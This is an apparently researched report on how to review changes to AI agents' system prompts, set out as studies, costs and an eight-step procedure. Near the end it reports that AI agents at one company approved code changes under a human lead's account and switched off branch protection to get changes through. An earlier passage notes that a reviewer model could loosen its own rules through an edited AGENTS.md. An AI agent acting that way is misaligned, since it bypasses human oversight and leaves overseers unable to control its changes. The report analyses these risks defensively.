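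The size of a diff is a poor guide to its effect. The length limit was two sentences long, and Anthropic's 80% cut had no measurable effect on its coding scores. These are only two cases, though, and tianpan.co's stories of disastrous three-word edits seem to be illustrations. Nobody appears to have measured how closely the size of a prompt change is related to the size of its effect.

Reading a prompt exposes some defects faster and with more certainty than behavioural tests do, so it is wrong to claim that only tests count. If an instruction mentions a `public` directory that the project doesn't have, a reviewer who knows the project can correct it in a few seconds, whereas a test would need a task in which the agent looks for that directory.

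Tests are also weak evidence about rare failures. An agent that fails 1% of the time would still pass 300 representative runs in a row about one time in 20 (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). In a shop with 10,000 conversations a day, that agent would fail about 100 times daily.

The usual reply to advocates of testing is that tests cover only cases someone thought of. The blog tianpan.co favors testing, but its *The System Prompt That Grew Faster Than Your Eval Suite* (2026) makes the same point. It describes a prompt that has grown to 40 rules while its test suite gained about 20 cases, so passing the suite gives no information about most of the rules. Using software to improve the prompt doesn't solve this, because such software can fix known failures but can't discover new ones, as hamel.dev's *Should I stop writing prompts manually in favor of automated tools?* explains.

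This is mostly true, but a broad evaluation suite can reveal effects that nobody predicted, as long as it includes the affected tasks. For example, Anthropic presumably didn't expect the length limit to make the agent worse at coding, but its coding tests showed a drop.

A test suite can also preserve old mistakes. After Anthropic's announcement, the cloud company Upsun cut about 80% of its code review agent's prompt and checked the result on 25 hand-written cases. Upsun's *Prompts are the new legacy code* reports that the shorter prompt failed some cases the old one had passed. Five of those cases were faulty, and the old prompt had passed them only because it contained a phrase that happened to match them. Upsun removed the five cases and concluded that quality hadn't changed. Someone had to examine the failures to find the faulty cases, but removing cases after seeing the results can also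 hide a real loss in quality. With so few cases, the suite would reveal only a large loss.

Reviewers of instruction files often point out missing content, which gives some support to the claim that a reader can notice an omission, but how many omissions they overlook is unknown. Writing test cases can also reveal omissions, because whoever writes a case has to decide what the agent should do. Anthropic observes that two engineers who read the same specification may have different ideas about an unusual case. They will discover this when they try to agree on a passing answer.

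Readers have a clearer advantage when the intention itself is bad. Suppose someone at the shop adds an instruction to mention refunds only if a customer asks twice. If the same person writes the tests, the agent will pass them by following the instruction, and an evaluation of customer satisfaction might not include anyone who was owed a refund. A colleague who reads the line can object immediately. tianpan.co's *Prompt Diff Review as a Discipline* (2026) concedes that comparing outputs shows that something changed but not whether the change is good. But reviewers can judge only the intentions that the text reveals, and no experiment seems to have measured how often they notice a harmful one.

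## How well can language models review prompts?

Language models can find real contradictions in prompts for a few cents, but their rates of missed defects and false alarms are much less certain. Researchers who checked contradictions that models had flagged confirmed 7% in one study and 57% in another, and neither study counted what the models had missed. Mason's *Arbiter*, published in March 2026 and corrected that October, had models review prompts in two ways, by checking pairs of instructions against fixed rules and by reading the whole text with no particular goal.

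### Checking pairs of instructions against rules

Mason applied the rules only to Claude Code's system prompt, in three steps:

1. Mason divided the prompt into 56 blocks and labelled each by hand. The labels include the block's subject and whether it requires something, forbids something, gives advice or only informs.
2. Five rules define the faults to look for. One block may require what another forbids, cover the same ground as another, repeat another word for word, leave its priority unclear, or depend on another block without mentioning it.
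3. A program applies the rules to the blocks. Ordinary code is enough for repeated wording and unclear priority. The other three rules also use a language model.

Mason puts the full number of checks at 15,680 (56 × 56 × 5). Counting each pair of different blocks only once gives 7,700. The program reduces this to between 100 and 200 by skipping pairs that a rule can't apply to, such as blocks on unrelated subjects.

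The TodoWrite contradiction shows how the method works. One passage requires the agent to "ALWAYS use" this task-list tool, so it is labeled a requirement. The instructions for committing code include "NEVER use TodoWrite", so they are labeled a prohibition. Because both concern the same tool, the program compares them, and the first rule flags the pair.

The analysis produced 21 conflicts:

| Type | Number | Example |
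|---|---|---|
| Direct contradiction | 4 | The agent must always use TodoWrite, but never while committing code. |
| Overlap | 13 | The rule to read a file before editing it appears in three places, worded differently. |
| Unclear priority | 2 | General advice favours running steps in parallel, but the commit instructions set a fixed order. |
| Hidden dependency | 2 | Plan mode restricts the file-editing tools, and a general rule forbids using the command line instead. |

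Mason judges that a program could detect 20 of the 21 without a language model, because they depend only on labels or exact wording. But a person supplied the labels, and labelling takes much of the understanding that the program lacks. If someone labelled the shop's instruction to "always do what it takes to satisfy an unhappy customer" as about tone, the program would never compare it with the 30-day limit on refunds.

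Not all of the 21 conflicts are defects, either. All four contradictions involve TodoWrite, and a model might sensibly treat the ban as an exception to the general rule. Mason didn't run the agent to check whether it does. The 13 overlaps were consistent at the time, so the risk is that someone will later edit one copy and forget the others.

The method has no measured detection rate or precision. Mason identified the 21 conflicts by hand and used the same list as both the result and the answer key. No second person has labelled the prompt.

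### Ten models read the same prompt

Fixed rules can find only the kinds of fault that someone has thought of. For the open-ended review, Mason gave a model the whole prompt and asked it to read carefully and note anything interesting. A different model then received the prompt together with the first model's findings, which it was not to repeat, and so on. Each model also rated its findings from "curious" to "alarming" and recommended whether to send another reader. Claude Code's prompt went through ten models:

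| Pass | Model | New findings | Recommended another pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 21 | Yes |
| 2 | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9 | Yes |
| 3 | Kimi K2.5 | 14 | Yes |
| 4 | DeepSeek V3.2 | 12 | Yes |
| 5 | Grok 4.1 | 10 | Yes |
| 6 | Llama 4 Maverick | 5 | Yes |
| 7 | MiniMax M2.5 | 20 | Yes |
| 8 | Qwen3-235B | 3 | No |
| 9 | GLM 4.7 | 14 | No |
| 10 | GPT-OSS 120B | 8 | No |

The eighth model's output indicated no need to continue, but the next two models produced 22 more findings, so such output is poor evidence that a review is complete. Mason stopped reviewing the Codex CLI and Gemini CLI prompts the first time a model's output recommended stopping, after two and three passes respectively, and may have missed many problems.

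The three reviews produced 152 findings, of which 116 concerned Claude Code, 15 Codex CLI and 21 Gemini CLI. Claude Code had more findings mostly because its prompt was reviewed in more passes. After two passes it had 30 findings, only twice as many as Codex CLI's prompt, which is less than a third as long. The reviewing models rated 93 of the 152 findings as no more than "curious" or "notable".

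A reader can confirm some of the findings from the prompts themselves. For example, Gemini CLI's prompt requires a one-sentence explanation before every tool call, but it also limits output to fewer than three lines and forbids mechanical narration of tool use. An agent that needs to make five tool calls can hardly follow all three instructions.

Other findings depend on how the rest of the program works. When a conversation grows too long, Gemini CLI replaces it with a summary in a fixed format. The format has no field for preferences that the user has asked the agent to remember, so one model predicted that they would be lost. They would survive if the program also stored them elsewhere and reloaded them, but the summary format alone doesn't show whether it does. Mason cites a fix by Google as independent confirmation, but that fix was for an endless loop in the summarising step and did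 not address saved preferences.

### What the corrections changed

The first version of the paper named human review and agreement between models as safeguards against invented findings. After an outside review, Mason withdrew both. Mason had read the findings but recorded no verdict on any of them, so nobody knows their precision. The models could not have confirmed each other's findings either, because each had been told not to repeat them.

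About 11 of the 152 findings would be real if the precision were 7%, and about 87 if it were 57%. Either way, checking the findings costs far more than producing them. The models cost $0.27 for all three prompts, not counting one pass covered by a subscription, while a person who spent five minutes on each finding would need almost 13 hours.

Mason had also claimed that different models find different kinds of defect. Kimi K2.5, for example, produced nearly all the findings about cost and resources. The corrected paper presents this only as a hypothesis, because any model that must avoid repeating earlier models' findings will report something different. The same model run ten times might have produced just as much variety. Mason expects a test of this to cost less than a dollar.

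### How often developers act on automated comments

Automated review of code has a longer record. *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (Sun, Kuang and colleagues, 2025) compared 4,486 comments that four automated tools made on GitHub pull requests with 1,166 comments that people wrote in the same projects over the same periods.

| Source of comments | Comments | No specific suggestion | Led to a code change |
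|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-CodeReview (comments on whole files) | 2,831 | 40% | 4.2% |
| code-review-gpt (comments on whole files) | 773 | 20% | 0.9% |
| ai-pr-reviewer (comments on particular lines) | 713 | 23% | 19.2% |
| ai-codereviewer (comments on particular lines) | 169 | 6% | 6.5% |
| People | 1,166 | 20% | 60.0% |

A language model did this sorting. On 150 comments that people had also classified, it correctly identified whether a comment had led to a change about 91% of the time, which is accurate enough for differences this large. But whether a comment led to a change is only a rough sign of its quality, because an author can ignore a correct comment from a program more easily than one from a colleague whose approval they need.

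The tools used models from the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generations, so the percentages are out of date. OpenAI later trained a model specifically to review code. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reports that this model reviews every pull request at OpenAI, and that authors change their code in response to 52.7% of its comments. This figure is not directly comparable with the 60% for people in the older study, because OpenAI's engineers often have an AI agent make the correction, so acting on a comment takes them little effort.

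The team deliberately let the reviewer miss some bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms, because developers stop using a tool that wastes their time. They want each comment to have a positive expected value, which they calculate roughly like this:

value = P(correct) × saving − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose that catching a real defect in a prompt saves an hour, checking a comment takes five minutes, and a false alarm wastes another ten minutes. On average, a comment then saves about 25 minutes if the reviewer's precision is 57% and loses about ten minutes if it is 7%. Comments break even at a precision of about 21%.

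OpenAI's reviewer also improved when it could search the whole repository and run code. With only the diff, the general-purpose model GPT-5 found many important problems but raised many false alarms. Prompt review probably benefits from context in the same way, though this is an inference from code review. A model given only the shop's three-line refund change has no access to the 60-day promise elsewhere in the prompt. It might also report that the agent can't open tickets even though it has a tool for that.

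### Letting a model block a change

Some companies now let a model block a code change as well as comment on it. OpenAI sends every engineer's pull request through an automated security review that can block it without human involvement, according to Four Signals' *OpenAI gave an AI the power to block its own engineers’ code* (2026), a summary of an article in The New Stack. Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) describes a system that can also block changes, using up to seven specialised model reviewers and a coordinator. GitHub's *Code scanning shows AI security detections on pull requests* (2026), however, describes the company's AI security findings as informational, and they don't prevent a merge.

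False alarms waste more time when they block a change. If wrongly blocking a prompt change wastes an hour instead of ten minutes, the break-even precision in the earlier example rises from 21% to 54%. Researchers measured 57% precision for contradictions in instruction files, which would barely be enough.

Field reports don't show whether language models are ready to review prompts. *RADAR at Meta* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a system that has reviewed more than 535,000 changes at Meta and let more than 331,000 into the company's code. The accepted changes caused production incidents at one-fiftieth the rate of changes that people reviewed. But the system's full name, Risk Aware Diff Auto Review, suggests that it selects changes by risk. If it accepts mainly low-risk changes, they would have caused few incidents under any kind of review.

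Newer models probably find more bugs. CodeRabbit, a company that sells automated code review, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. *GPT-6 Astra in code review* (Thorelli and Al-Hossami, 2026) reports a gain of about 4% in known bugs caught. The gain alone doesn't show what share of the known bugs the model caught.

### How a model's review affects the person who reads it

In most teams a person still decides, often after seeing the model's comments. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) tested how those comments change the person's own review. Twenty-nine developers carried out 72 reviews of short Java or Python programs, in which the researchers had planted 48 defects in total. The developers worked alone for a third of the reviews, started from a GPT-4 review for another third, and started from a review that named every planted defect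 for the rest. The researchers wrote the reviews that named every defect, but presented them as automatic.

| | No review supplied | GPT-4's review supplied | Complete review supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted defects found | 50% (median) | 50% (median) | Usually 100% |
| Problems reported per review, on average | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Average time | 42 minutes | 56 minutes | 57 minutes |
| Different lines that drew a comment, in all 24 reviews | 484 | 371 | 407 |
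| Average confidence (1 to 5) | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

GPT-4 had named 42% of the planted defects on average. If the developers had then found half of the rest, as people working alone might have, they would have reached about 71%, but they reached only 50%. GPT-4 may have missed the harder defects, which people would miss too, so the 71% estimate may be somewhat too high. Even so, the developers seem to have added little to the planted defects GPT-4 had already listed.

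The locations of the reviewers' comments support the same conclusion. Individual reviews covered about as many lines with GPT-4's help as without it, but together they covered fewer different lines, because reviewers concentrated on the passages GPT-4 had flagged. A team that assigns two people to a prompt to get two independent readings would lose some of that independence if it showed both of them the same automated review first.

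The complete review is more informative than GPT-4's results because it imitates a far better tool. GPT-4's failings matter little today, and its extra findings were mostly minor. Developers given the complete review accepted nearly all of its comments but saved no time, apparently because they still had to understand and check each one. The time differences could be due to chance, so the experiment doesn't show that automated reviews slow people down. Every comment in the complete review was correct, so the experiment didn't test how well people would recognise a convincing false alarm from such a tool.

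Tufano and colleagues recommend that people do their own review before seeing the automated one. This seems right for prompts too, though it will not save time. Spadini and colleagues found that a single comment, apparently from a human reviewer, helped people notice a similar defect and did no clear harm elsewhere. A single comment may suggest a kind of defect to look for, whereas a long list may make reviewers think someone has already done the searching. No experiment described here directly compared a single comment with a long list.

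### Which human limits apply to a model?

Fatigue mostly doesn't affect a language model's reviews. A model starts each new session in the same state, so the fiftieth prompt of the day gets the same quality of reading as the first. This holds only if the team starts a new session for each review, because a long conversation fills up with material about earlier prompts.

A prompt's length probably affects how well models review it. In Mason's open-ended review of Claude Code's prompt, the first model reported 21 findings, and nine more models added 95. Many of these may be trivial or wrong, but one pass by one model doesn't produce everything that models will report about a long prompt.

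Comparing two blocks at a time, as in Mason's rule-based method, avoids most of the difficulty because the model never has to search a long text. However, it misses conflicts that involve three instructions. The shop's prompt might contain these:

- Settle every refund request before the conversation ends.
- Refunds over $100 need the billing team's approval.
- The billing team answers tickets the next working day.

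Any two of these are compatible, but together they make it impossible to handle a $150 refund correctly.

People find fewer defects in the last file they read. Neither Mason nor Trębacz and colleagues report whether a model's detection rate depends on the defect's position. A team can test its own reviewer for this by inserting the same contradiction near the beginning, middle or end of otherwise identical prompts and having the model review each version 20 times. The same test would not work on a person, who would remember the contradiction from the first reading.

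Checklists are much more practical for models than for people. A person searching Claude Code's prompt separately for each of 25 questions would take about 43 hours at NASA's rate for reviewing requirements. The nine paid passes in Mason's study cost about 2.6 cents each, so 25 would cost around 66 cents. Having people check the model's findings would still cost more than the passes, and separate searches may produce more false alarms.

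Instructions affect what a model reports, but a checklist doesn't necessarily help it find more problems. Trębacz and colleagues' reviewer caught more bugs when asked to share as many findings as possible, and raised fewer false alarms when asked to report only the most critical ones. Telling human reviewers to look for security problems has a similar effect. A list of suspected faults may also be a poor starting point. OpenAI's *Why Codex Security Doesn’t Include a SAST Report* (2026) explains that the company's security reviewer begins with the design and intended behaviour of the whole program rather than a conventional code scanner's warnings. This is because the hardest vulnerabilities often occur where the code contains a security check that doesn't guarantee what it should.

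Teams can also give OpenAI's code reviewer their own rules by writing them in AGENTS.md, as OpenAI's *Review GitHub pull requests with Codex* explains. If someone edits AGENTS.md and the reviewer loads the edited version, the change could relax the rules for its own review. More generally, a model reviewing a prompt may start to follow the instructions it is supposed to assess. Both risks are inferences. A team can guard against the first by keeping the review rules in a file that the change can't alter.

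### Are two models as good as two reviewers?

Two people who review separately tend to notice different defects, and models seem to as well. *Three AI Models Scanned the Same Code. Their Bug Lists Barely Overlapped* (Smith, 2026) describes a single comparison in which the models reported mostly different bugs. Low overlap could mean that each model finds real defects that the others miss, or that each reports different false positives.

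False alarms also distort capture-recapture, which estimates the total number of defects from the overlap between two lists. Suppose two models each report 20 defects, of which ten are real. Five of the real defects appear on both lists, and none of the false alarms do. The real defects alone give an estimate of 20 (10 × 10 / 5), but all the reports together give 80 (20 × 20 / 5), because the false alarms lengthen both lists without adding to the overlap. Someone has to check the findings and remove false alarms before using the formula.

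If two models miss the same problems, the estimate comes out too low and the second model adds little to the first. Mason warns that leading models may share blind spots because they learn from similar data, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between independent reviewers.

Results from OpenAI are consistent with this, at least for a model that reviews its own work. Its code-writing agent and code reviewer use the same underlying model. The reviewer found a smaller share of the known bugs in the agent's code than in code written by people. Pull request authors also acted on 46% of its comments when the agent had written the code, compared with 53% when a person had. One possible reason is that the agent had already corrected the mistakes it could recognise, leaving those that neither it nor the reviewer could detect. But Trębacz and colleagues point out that the agent's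 code may simply be harder to review. The comparable case for prompts is a model reviewing an instruction file that it wrote.

### Should the model that follows a prompt also review it?

Mason argues that a model can't audit the prompt it is following, so the audit has to come from outside. The model can carry on with a task despite conflicting instructions because it smooths over the conflicts, and in Mason's view this habit also prevents it from recognising them.

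Mason's own results count against the strongest version of this argument. Claude Opus 4.6 made the first pass over the prompt of Claude Code, an agent that runs on Claude models, and its main findings included structural contradictions. A model may well overlook a conflict while committing code but notice it when asked to read the prompt critically. The most important separation may be between following a prompt and reviewing it, which a new session with a different task provides.

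Relying on one model is still risky, because it may overlook an ambiguous word that it always interprets the same way. Suppose the shop's prompt offers refunds for "recent" orders, and the model always takes this to mean seven days. The same model may not flag "recent" when it reviews the prompt, whereas a different model or a person may read it as 30 days and ask which is correct.

The model that will run the prompt has an advantage as a reviewer because its reading is the one that affects customers. If another model finds "recent" ambiguous but the shop's model applies the word consistently, the ambiguity may do no harm until the shop changes models. The shop's model is therefore the right one to test, using conversations about orders of different ages and recording what it does. Asking it to predict its own behaviour is less reliable, because it may act differently from its description.

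A second model cannot supply an intention the author never wrote down. Both models might rate the 30-day limit as clear, consistent and easy to follow, even if the owner had wanted 60 days. Trębacz and colleagues fear that teams will treat a clean automated review as a guarantee of safety. The caching bug that made Claude Code forgetful had passed both automated and human review.

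## How would a prompt review built on this evidence run, step by step?

The procedure below combines the findings most likely to apply to prompts. Nobody has tested it as a whole, and the example is invented, including its defects and test results.

The online shop's support agent runs on a system prompt of about 700 words. An employee replaces its one-line refund rule with five new lines, which brings the prompt to 60 lines:

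```
   8  Your tools are find_order and issue_refund.
      ...
  12  ## Refunds
- 13  Offer a refund to any customer who is unhappy with an order.
+ 13  If an order is less than 30 days old, refund it.
+ 14  For older orders, open a ticket with the billing team.
+ 15  Treat large orders the same way, whatever their age.
+ 16  Say that the money will arrive within 3 working days.
+ 17  Keep every reply under 50 words.
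      ...
  51  Every product comes with a 60-day money-back promise.
```

A review tool would normally show only the refund section and a few lines around it. Lines 8 and 51 appear here because two of the seven defects depend on them:

1. Line 51 still promises refunds for 60 days.
2. The agent has no tool for opening a ticket.
3. No rule covers an order that the agent can't find.
4. The shop's policy counts the 30 days from delivery, but an order's age normally runs from the day of purchase.
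5. "Large" could refer to price or to the number of items. The author means orders over $200.
6. The payment company can take ten working days to return the money.
7. The 50-word limit makes the agent leave out steps that customers need, which nobody knows yet.

### Step 1: State the intended behaviour

The author writes down what should change and what shouldn't: "Orders delivered less than 30 days ago get a refund. Older orders, and any over $200, go to the billing team. Replies get shorter, but customers still receive every step they need. Nothing else changes."

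Without this statement, a reader could only suspect defects 4 and 5, because the prompt doesn't show which date or what kind of "large" the author meant. Experienced code reviewers nearly always begin with this kind of background, but only 7% of the commit messages in the 2024 study of prompt changes gave any detail.

The author should also submit the prompt change in its own pull request. Yang and colleagues found that 69% of the pull requests that changed an instruction file also changed other files. In a third of all the pull requests, reviewers commented on other parts of the change but not on the instruction file. With a separate pull request, reviewers have nothing else to comment on, but it is an inference that this improves the review.

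### Step 2: Run automated checks

A short script looks for repeated lines, broken links and tool names that don't match the agent's actual tools. It finds nothing here, because line 14 mentions a ticket without naming a tool. A language model then searches the prompt for conflicting rules in a new session. It reports three conflicts, but only the 60-day promise is a real one. The team doesn't show these results to its two readers until they have finished reading the prompt, because developers who started from GPT-4's review of some code added little to what it had found.

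The model's check can't replace a human reader. Yang and colleagues had three coding agents, with access to the whole repository, review 446 of the pull requests, on which people had raised 1,912 concerns. OpenCode, running a DeepSeek model, raised 3.9% of those concerns, Claude Code 3.2% and Codex 1.3%. Together they raised 6.9%. The best agent raised 8 of the 111 concerns about contradictions and other inconsistencies.

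The researchers overstate their results when they conclude that AI reviewers are "structurally blind" to matters of judgement. They ran each product's ordinary review command once, without directing it at particular kinds of defect, and nearly a third of Codex's reviews were very short. They also gave an agent no credit for finding a real problem that no person had mentioned. A model told to look only for conflicts may do better, but the results give no reason to drop the human readers.

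A model reviewer needs the surrounding material as much as a person does. Anthropic retested its code reviewer on the changes behind the caching bug that had made Claude Code forgetful. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had all the relevant repositories, while Opus 4.6 missed it. The test covered only one bug, which was in code rather than in a prompt.

There is little basis for having the script block a change because it goes against popular advice about the length of a prompt or the best place for important rules. According to *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026), nobody had validated such advice, including a recommendation to keep CLAUDE.md files under about 300 lines, by varying one feature at a time.

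### Step 3: Have two people read separately

Both readers receive the whole prompt, the tool list, the refund policy and the author's statement. The first starts at line 1 and does the reading tasks described earlier on tool permissions and missing cases. The second, ideally someone from the support team, starts at line 31 and looks for conflicting rules and wrong outside references. Each then reads the prompt once more without a task. That reading takes about six minutes at NASA's rate for requirements, so each person spends most of their hour on the tasks.

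Reviewers need the whole prompt because they seldom discuss anything beyond the change itself. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) covers 92,042 comments on AI agents' code changes. Only 6.5% of the comments named existing code outside the change. Some reviewers surely considered other code without naming it, so the share who looked further is probably higher. In *Who Approved This?* (2026), Manji asked the two software engineers at Bashi AI, a small London company that builds credit-analysis software, when their reviews had made a difference. Both said it was when they had tested a change against something outside the diff.

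The team uses two readers because pairs found far more faults than individuals in Hatton's experiment with code. The readers don't meet, because students who inspected requirements documents found more faults when they searched alone twice than when they held a meeting.

The evidence for giving readers different tasks is weaker. It comes from requirements documents, and one replication failed. The evidence for having readers start in different places comes from an experiment with about 250 lines of code. Position probably matters less in a 60-line prompt, but starting in different places takes no extra effort.

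### Step 4: Log the findings and estimate what is left

The author and the readers combine their lists in one log:

| Defect | First reader | Second reader | Model's check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60-day promise | Found | Found | Found |
| No ticket tool | Found | Found | |
| Order the agent can't find | Found | | |
| 30 days from purchase or delivery | Found | Found | |
| Meaning of "large" | Found | | |
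| Time for the money to arrive | | Found | |
| 50-word limit | | | |

The first reader noticed the date problem while working through the missing cases, by asking what should happen to an order that arrived two weeks late. The second reader noticed that the ticket tool was missing while checking outside references against the tool list.

The log also includes false alarms, with the reason for rejecting each, so the team can calculate the precision of each reader and of the automated check.

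The first reader found five defects and the second found four, with three in common. Capture-recapture gives an estimated total of 6.7 (5 × 4 / 3). The readers found six different defects between them, so about one should remain. That is correct here, but partly by luck, because there are so few defects.

The readers' different tasks also bias the estimate upward, while defects that no one can see by reading, such as the effect of the 50-word limit, bias it downward. For a single change, the estimate is useful mainly as a warning. If both readers found several defects but almost none in common, a third reading is probably worthwhile.

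Combining the results from many changes makes the estimate less subject to chance, but it doesn't remove either bias. Suppose that over 20 changes the first readers found 60 defects and the second readers found 50, with 30 in common. The estimated total is 100, and the readers found 80 of them.

### Step 5: Correct and recheck

The author deletes line 51 and rewrites the refund section. A programmer also has to build the ticket tool, but that work doesn't count as part of the review.

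```
  ## Refunds
  If an order cost $200 or less and arrived less than 30 days ago, refund it.
  For every other refund request, or if you can't find the order, use open_ticket.
  Say that the money can take up to 10 working days to arrive.
  Keep every reply under 50 words.
```

These corrections affect five of the 60 lines, or 8%, so under Fagan's rule the team would inspect the whole text again. That takes a long time for a long program, but only a few minutes for a prompt this short. The second reader rereads it and notices that customers whose parcels never arrived will now have to wait for the billing team. The author confirms that this is intended and adds it to the statement. Fagan didn't measure how many defects such a recheck catches.

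### Step 6: Evaluate, then ablate

The team has 80 test requests, 40 about refunds and 40 asking how to return an item. Before running them, it has to decide which results would stop the release. *From Prompting to Engineering* (2026), a research agenda from a workshop, lists this as an unsolved problem, because a model's answers vary even when the prompt stays the same. The team decides not to release the change if the agent makes any refund outside the policy, or if clearly fewer replies than before the change contain every step for returning an item.

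| Prompt | Replies with every return step, out of 40 |
|---|---|
| Old prompt | 38 |
| Corrected prompt | 26 |
| Corrected prompt without the 50-word limit | 37 |

The first two rows show that something in the change does harm. The ablation in the third row shows that the length limit is the cause, since the prompts in the second and third rows differ only in that line. Both readers had considered the line reasonable. The author replaces it with "Keep replies short, but include every step the customer has to take", and 36 of 40 replies are then complete. With so few requests, the team can't distinguish 36 from 37 or 38.

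This step has the most direct evidence, because Anthropic's ablations found a similar fault in Claude Code's real prompt, but that is only one case.

### Step 7: Release in stages

The shop first uses the new prompt in 5% of its 10,000 daily conversations. If a tenth of all conversations concern refunds, the new prompt handles 50 refund requests a day. A failure that affects 1% of refund requests has about a 40% chance of occurring at least once on the first day, and a 95% chance within six days. Someone also has to notice it. A program can compare every refund with the order's price and delivery date, and a person can read 20 conversations.

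The shop should store each conversation with the version of the prompt that produced it. *Prompts for Public-Sector LLMs Should Be Governed as Commons* (2026) proposes such records for public bodies, along with a right to veto or quarantine a prompt. The shop should also avoid releasing other changes in the same week as a prompt change. The three changes that made Claude Code worse affected different users at different times, and Anthropic at first found it hard to distinguish the complaints from normal variation in feedback.

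### Step 8: Follow up

A month later, the author searches complaints and conversations for defects that the review missed, logs each one, and turns it into a test request. If the search finds one more defect, the readings and tests together found seven of eight, or 88%. Like Fagan's 82%, this is an upper limit. The team repeats the tests whenever the shop changes models.

### What the steps rest on and cost

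The hours below are judgements for this example and add up the time of everyone involved.

| Step | Where researchers measured the main finding | Person-hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1. State the intention | Code (use of background); prompts (how rarely authors explain a change) | 0.25 |
| 2. Automated checks | Prompts | 0.25 |
| 3. Two separate readings | Code and requirements | 2 |
| 4. Log and estimate | Inferred for prompts | 0.5 |
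| 5. Correct and recheck | Inferred, from Fagan's experience with code | 0.5 |
| 6. Evaluate and ablate | Prompts | 2 |
| 7. Release in stages | Inferred | 0.5 |
| 8. Follow up | Inferred, from Fagan's practice with code | 0.5 |
| **Total** | | **6.5** |

Writing the test requests takes about seven more hours, at five minutes each, but it only has to be done once. A longer prompt mostly adds time to the third step.

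### When someone bypasses the review

None of these steps helps if an employee can change the prompt without going through them. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, 2025, someone at xAI edited the prompt of the Grok bot that answers posts on X. Grok then brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. In a statement that VentureBeat reprinted, xAI called the edit unauthorised and said that "our existing code review process for prompt changes was circumvented".

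It was the second such edit that year. In February, according to Fortune (2025), an employee had added an instruction to ignore sources accusing Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Users found the instruction because they could see the prompt.

After the May incident xAI promised three things:

- It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, where the public could comment on every change.
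- It would add checks so that employees couldn't modify the prompt without review.
- It would have a team on duty at all hours to respond to bad answers that automated systems missed.

Less than two months later, on July 7, an update to other code added outdated instructions to Grok's input, and the bot posted antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that the update was live for 16 hours. The company used ablations to find the lines responsible. One was an instruction to reply "just like a human" and keep the post engaging, which many reviewers would probably have approved.

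Publishing the prompts didn't help this time, because the faulty text was missing from the public history. In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, Willison blamed xAI's manual updates and recommended publishing each prompt automatically when it goes into use. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (November 2025) credited xAI with regularly releasing its prompts, but in April 2026 Willison described Anthropic as the only major AI lab that publishes them for its chat products. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) lists system prompts among the company's safeguards and covers insider threats and access controls, but doesn't describe how xAI reviews prompt changes.

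The July failure suggests that, just before each release, a program should compare the complete text the model will receive with the text people approved, and stop the release if they differ. Reviewing the prompt's own diff can't replace this check. Anthropic took a related precaution after its own problems by having more of its staff use the exact public version of Claude Code.

A required approval may not come from a person. At Bashi AI, GitHub blocked any change to the main code that lacked an approval from someone other than its author. From October 3, 2026, all 263 changes merged by people's accounts had one, but in 71 cases (27%) the only approval came from an AI agent using the account of Manji, the technical lead. Manji had personally decided some of these and left others to the agents, without recording which. A few days before October 3, agents had also switched the protection off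 to get individual changes through.

This evidence comes from a single company and mostly concerns changes to code, but a prompt kept on GitHub has the same weakness. Agents should have their own accounts, without permission to approve changes or alter the protection. The log should name the person who made the decision. Manji also wrote a program that checks afterwards whether each merged version had a valid approval and passed its tests. It needed only about a thousand automated queries for 786 pull requests, so a team could run it regularly.

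### What companies do now

GitLab's *Code Review process for Prompt Engineering* is a proposal from the software company GitLab, written because its engineers had no set steps to follow before merging a prompt. It has four:

1. An engineer tries out versions of the prompt.
2. The engineer submits the prompt together with any code it needs.
3. The engineer runs GitLab's evaluation framework and posts the results as a comment on the submission.
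4. Any backend maintainer, a programmer responsible for server code, approves and merges it.

Posting the test results where the approver will see them is a good idea and takes almost no effort. The last step is the weak point because the proposal doesn't specify what the maintainer should read or look for, and someone who knows the server code may know little about the people who use the feature. In the shop's case, such a reviewer could easily have missed how long refunds take.

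GitLab intended to put the process in its developer guides. Its *Prompt Engineering Guide* currently recommends preparing test data, automating tests and using the evaluation framework for larger projects, but has no steps for approving a change. GitLab may have dropped the proposal or documented it elsewhere.

The controls Anthropic has used since April 2026 are close to steps 6 and 7. The company has described its testing in more detail than how its staff read a prompt change.

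Most developers probably do much less. *Prompts as Software Engineering Artifacts* (Villamizar, Fischbach and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 74 software professionals in May 2025. Thirty-four followed no guidelines for prompts, and three mentioned organisation-wide standards. The survey mostly concerned prompts people write for their own programming work, so it is only indirect evidence about system prompts, and practices may have changed since. One obstacle is arranging human review of a model's outputs, which a practitioner interviewed for *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* (2025) could do only about once a month. Teams in that study relied on quick checks for most changes.

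### When to do less

A team that used the full procedure for ten changes a month would spend 65 hours on it, about 40% of one person's working time. Villamizar and colleagues warn that developers already worry about over-engineering their prompts, and for many changes that worry would be justified.

At $80 an hour, the procedure's 6.5 hours cost $520. If one change in five contains a serious defect, and the procedure catches three quarters of these, it prevents a serious defect in 15% of changes. By this rough calculation, it pays for itself if such a defect would do more than about $3,500 of damage ($520 / 0.15). The shop handles 1,000 refund requests a day, so if the agent wrongly paid $50 in 5% of them, it would lose $2,500 a day and exceed that amount on the second day. A wrong installation command in a small project might waste an hour of someone's time, which is well below the threshold.

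| Change | Suitable review | Person-hours |
|---|---|---|
| A corrected command in an instruction file | The author runs the command and a colleague reads the diff | 0.2 |
| A friendlier greeting for the support agent | A statement of intent, automated checks, one reader with the whole prompt and a few test conversations | 1.5 |
| Rules about money, private data, deleting files or which instruction takes priority | All eight steps | 6.5 |

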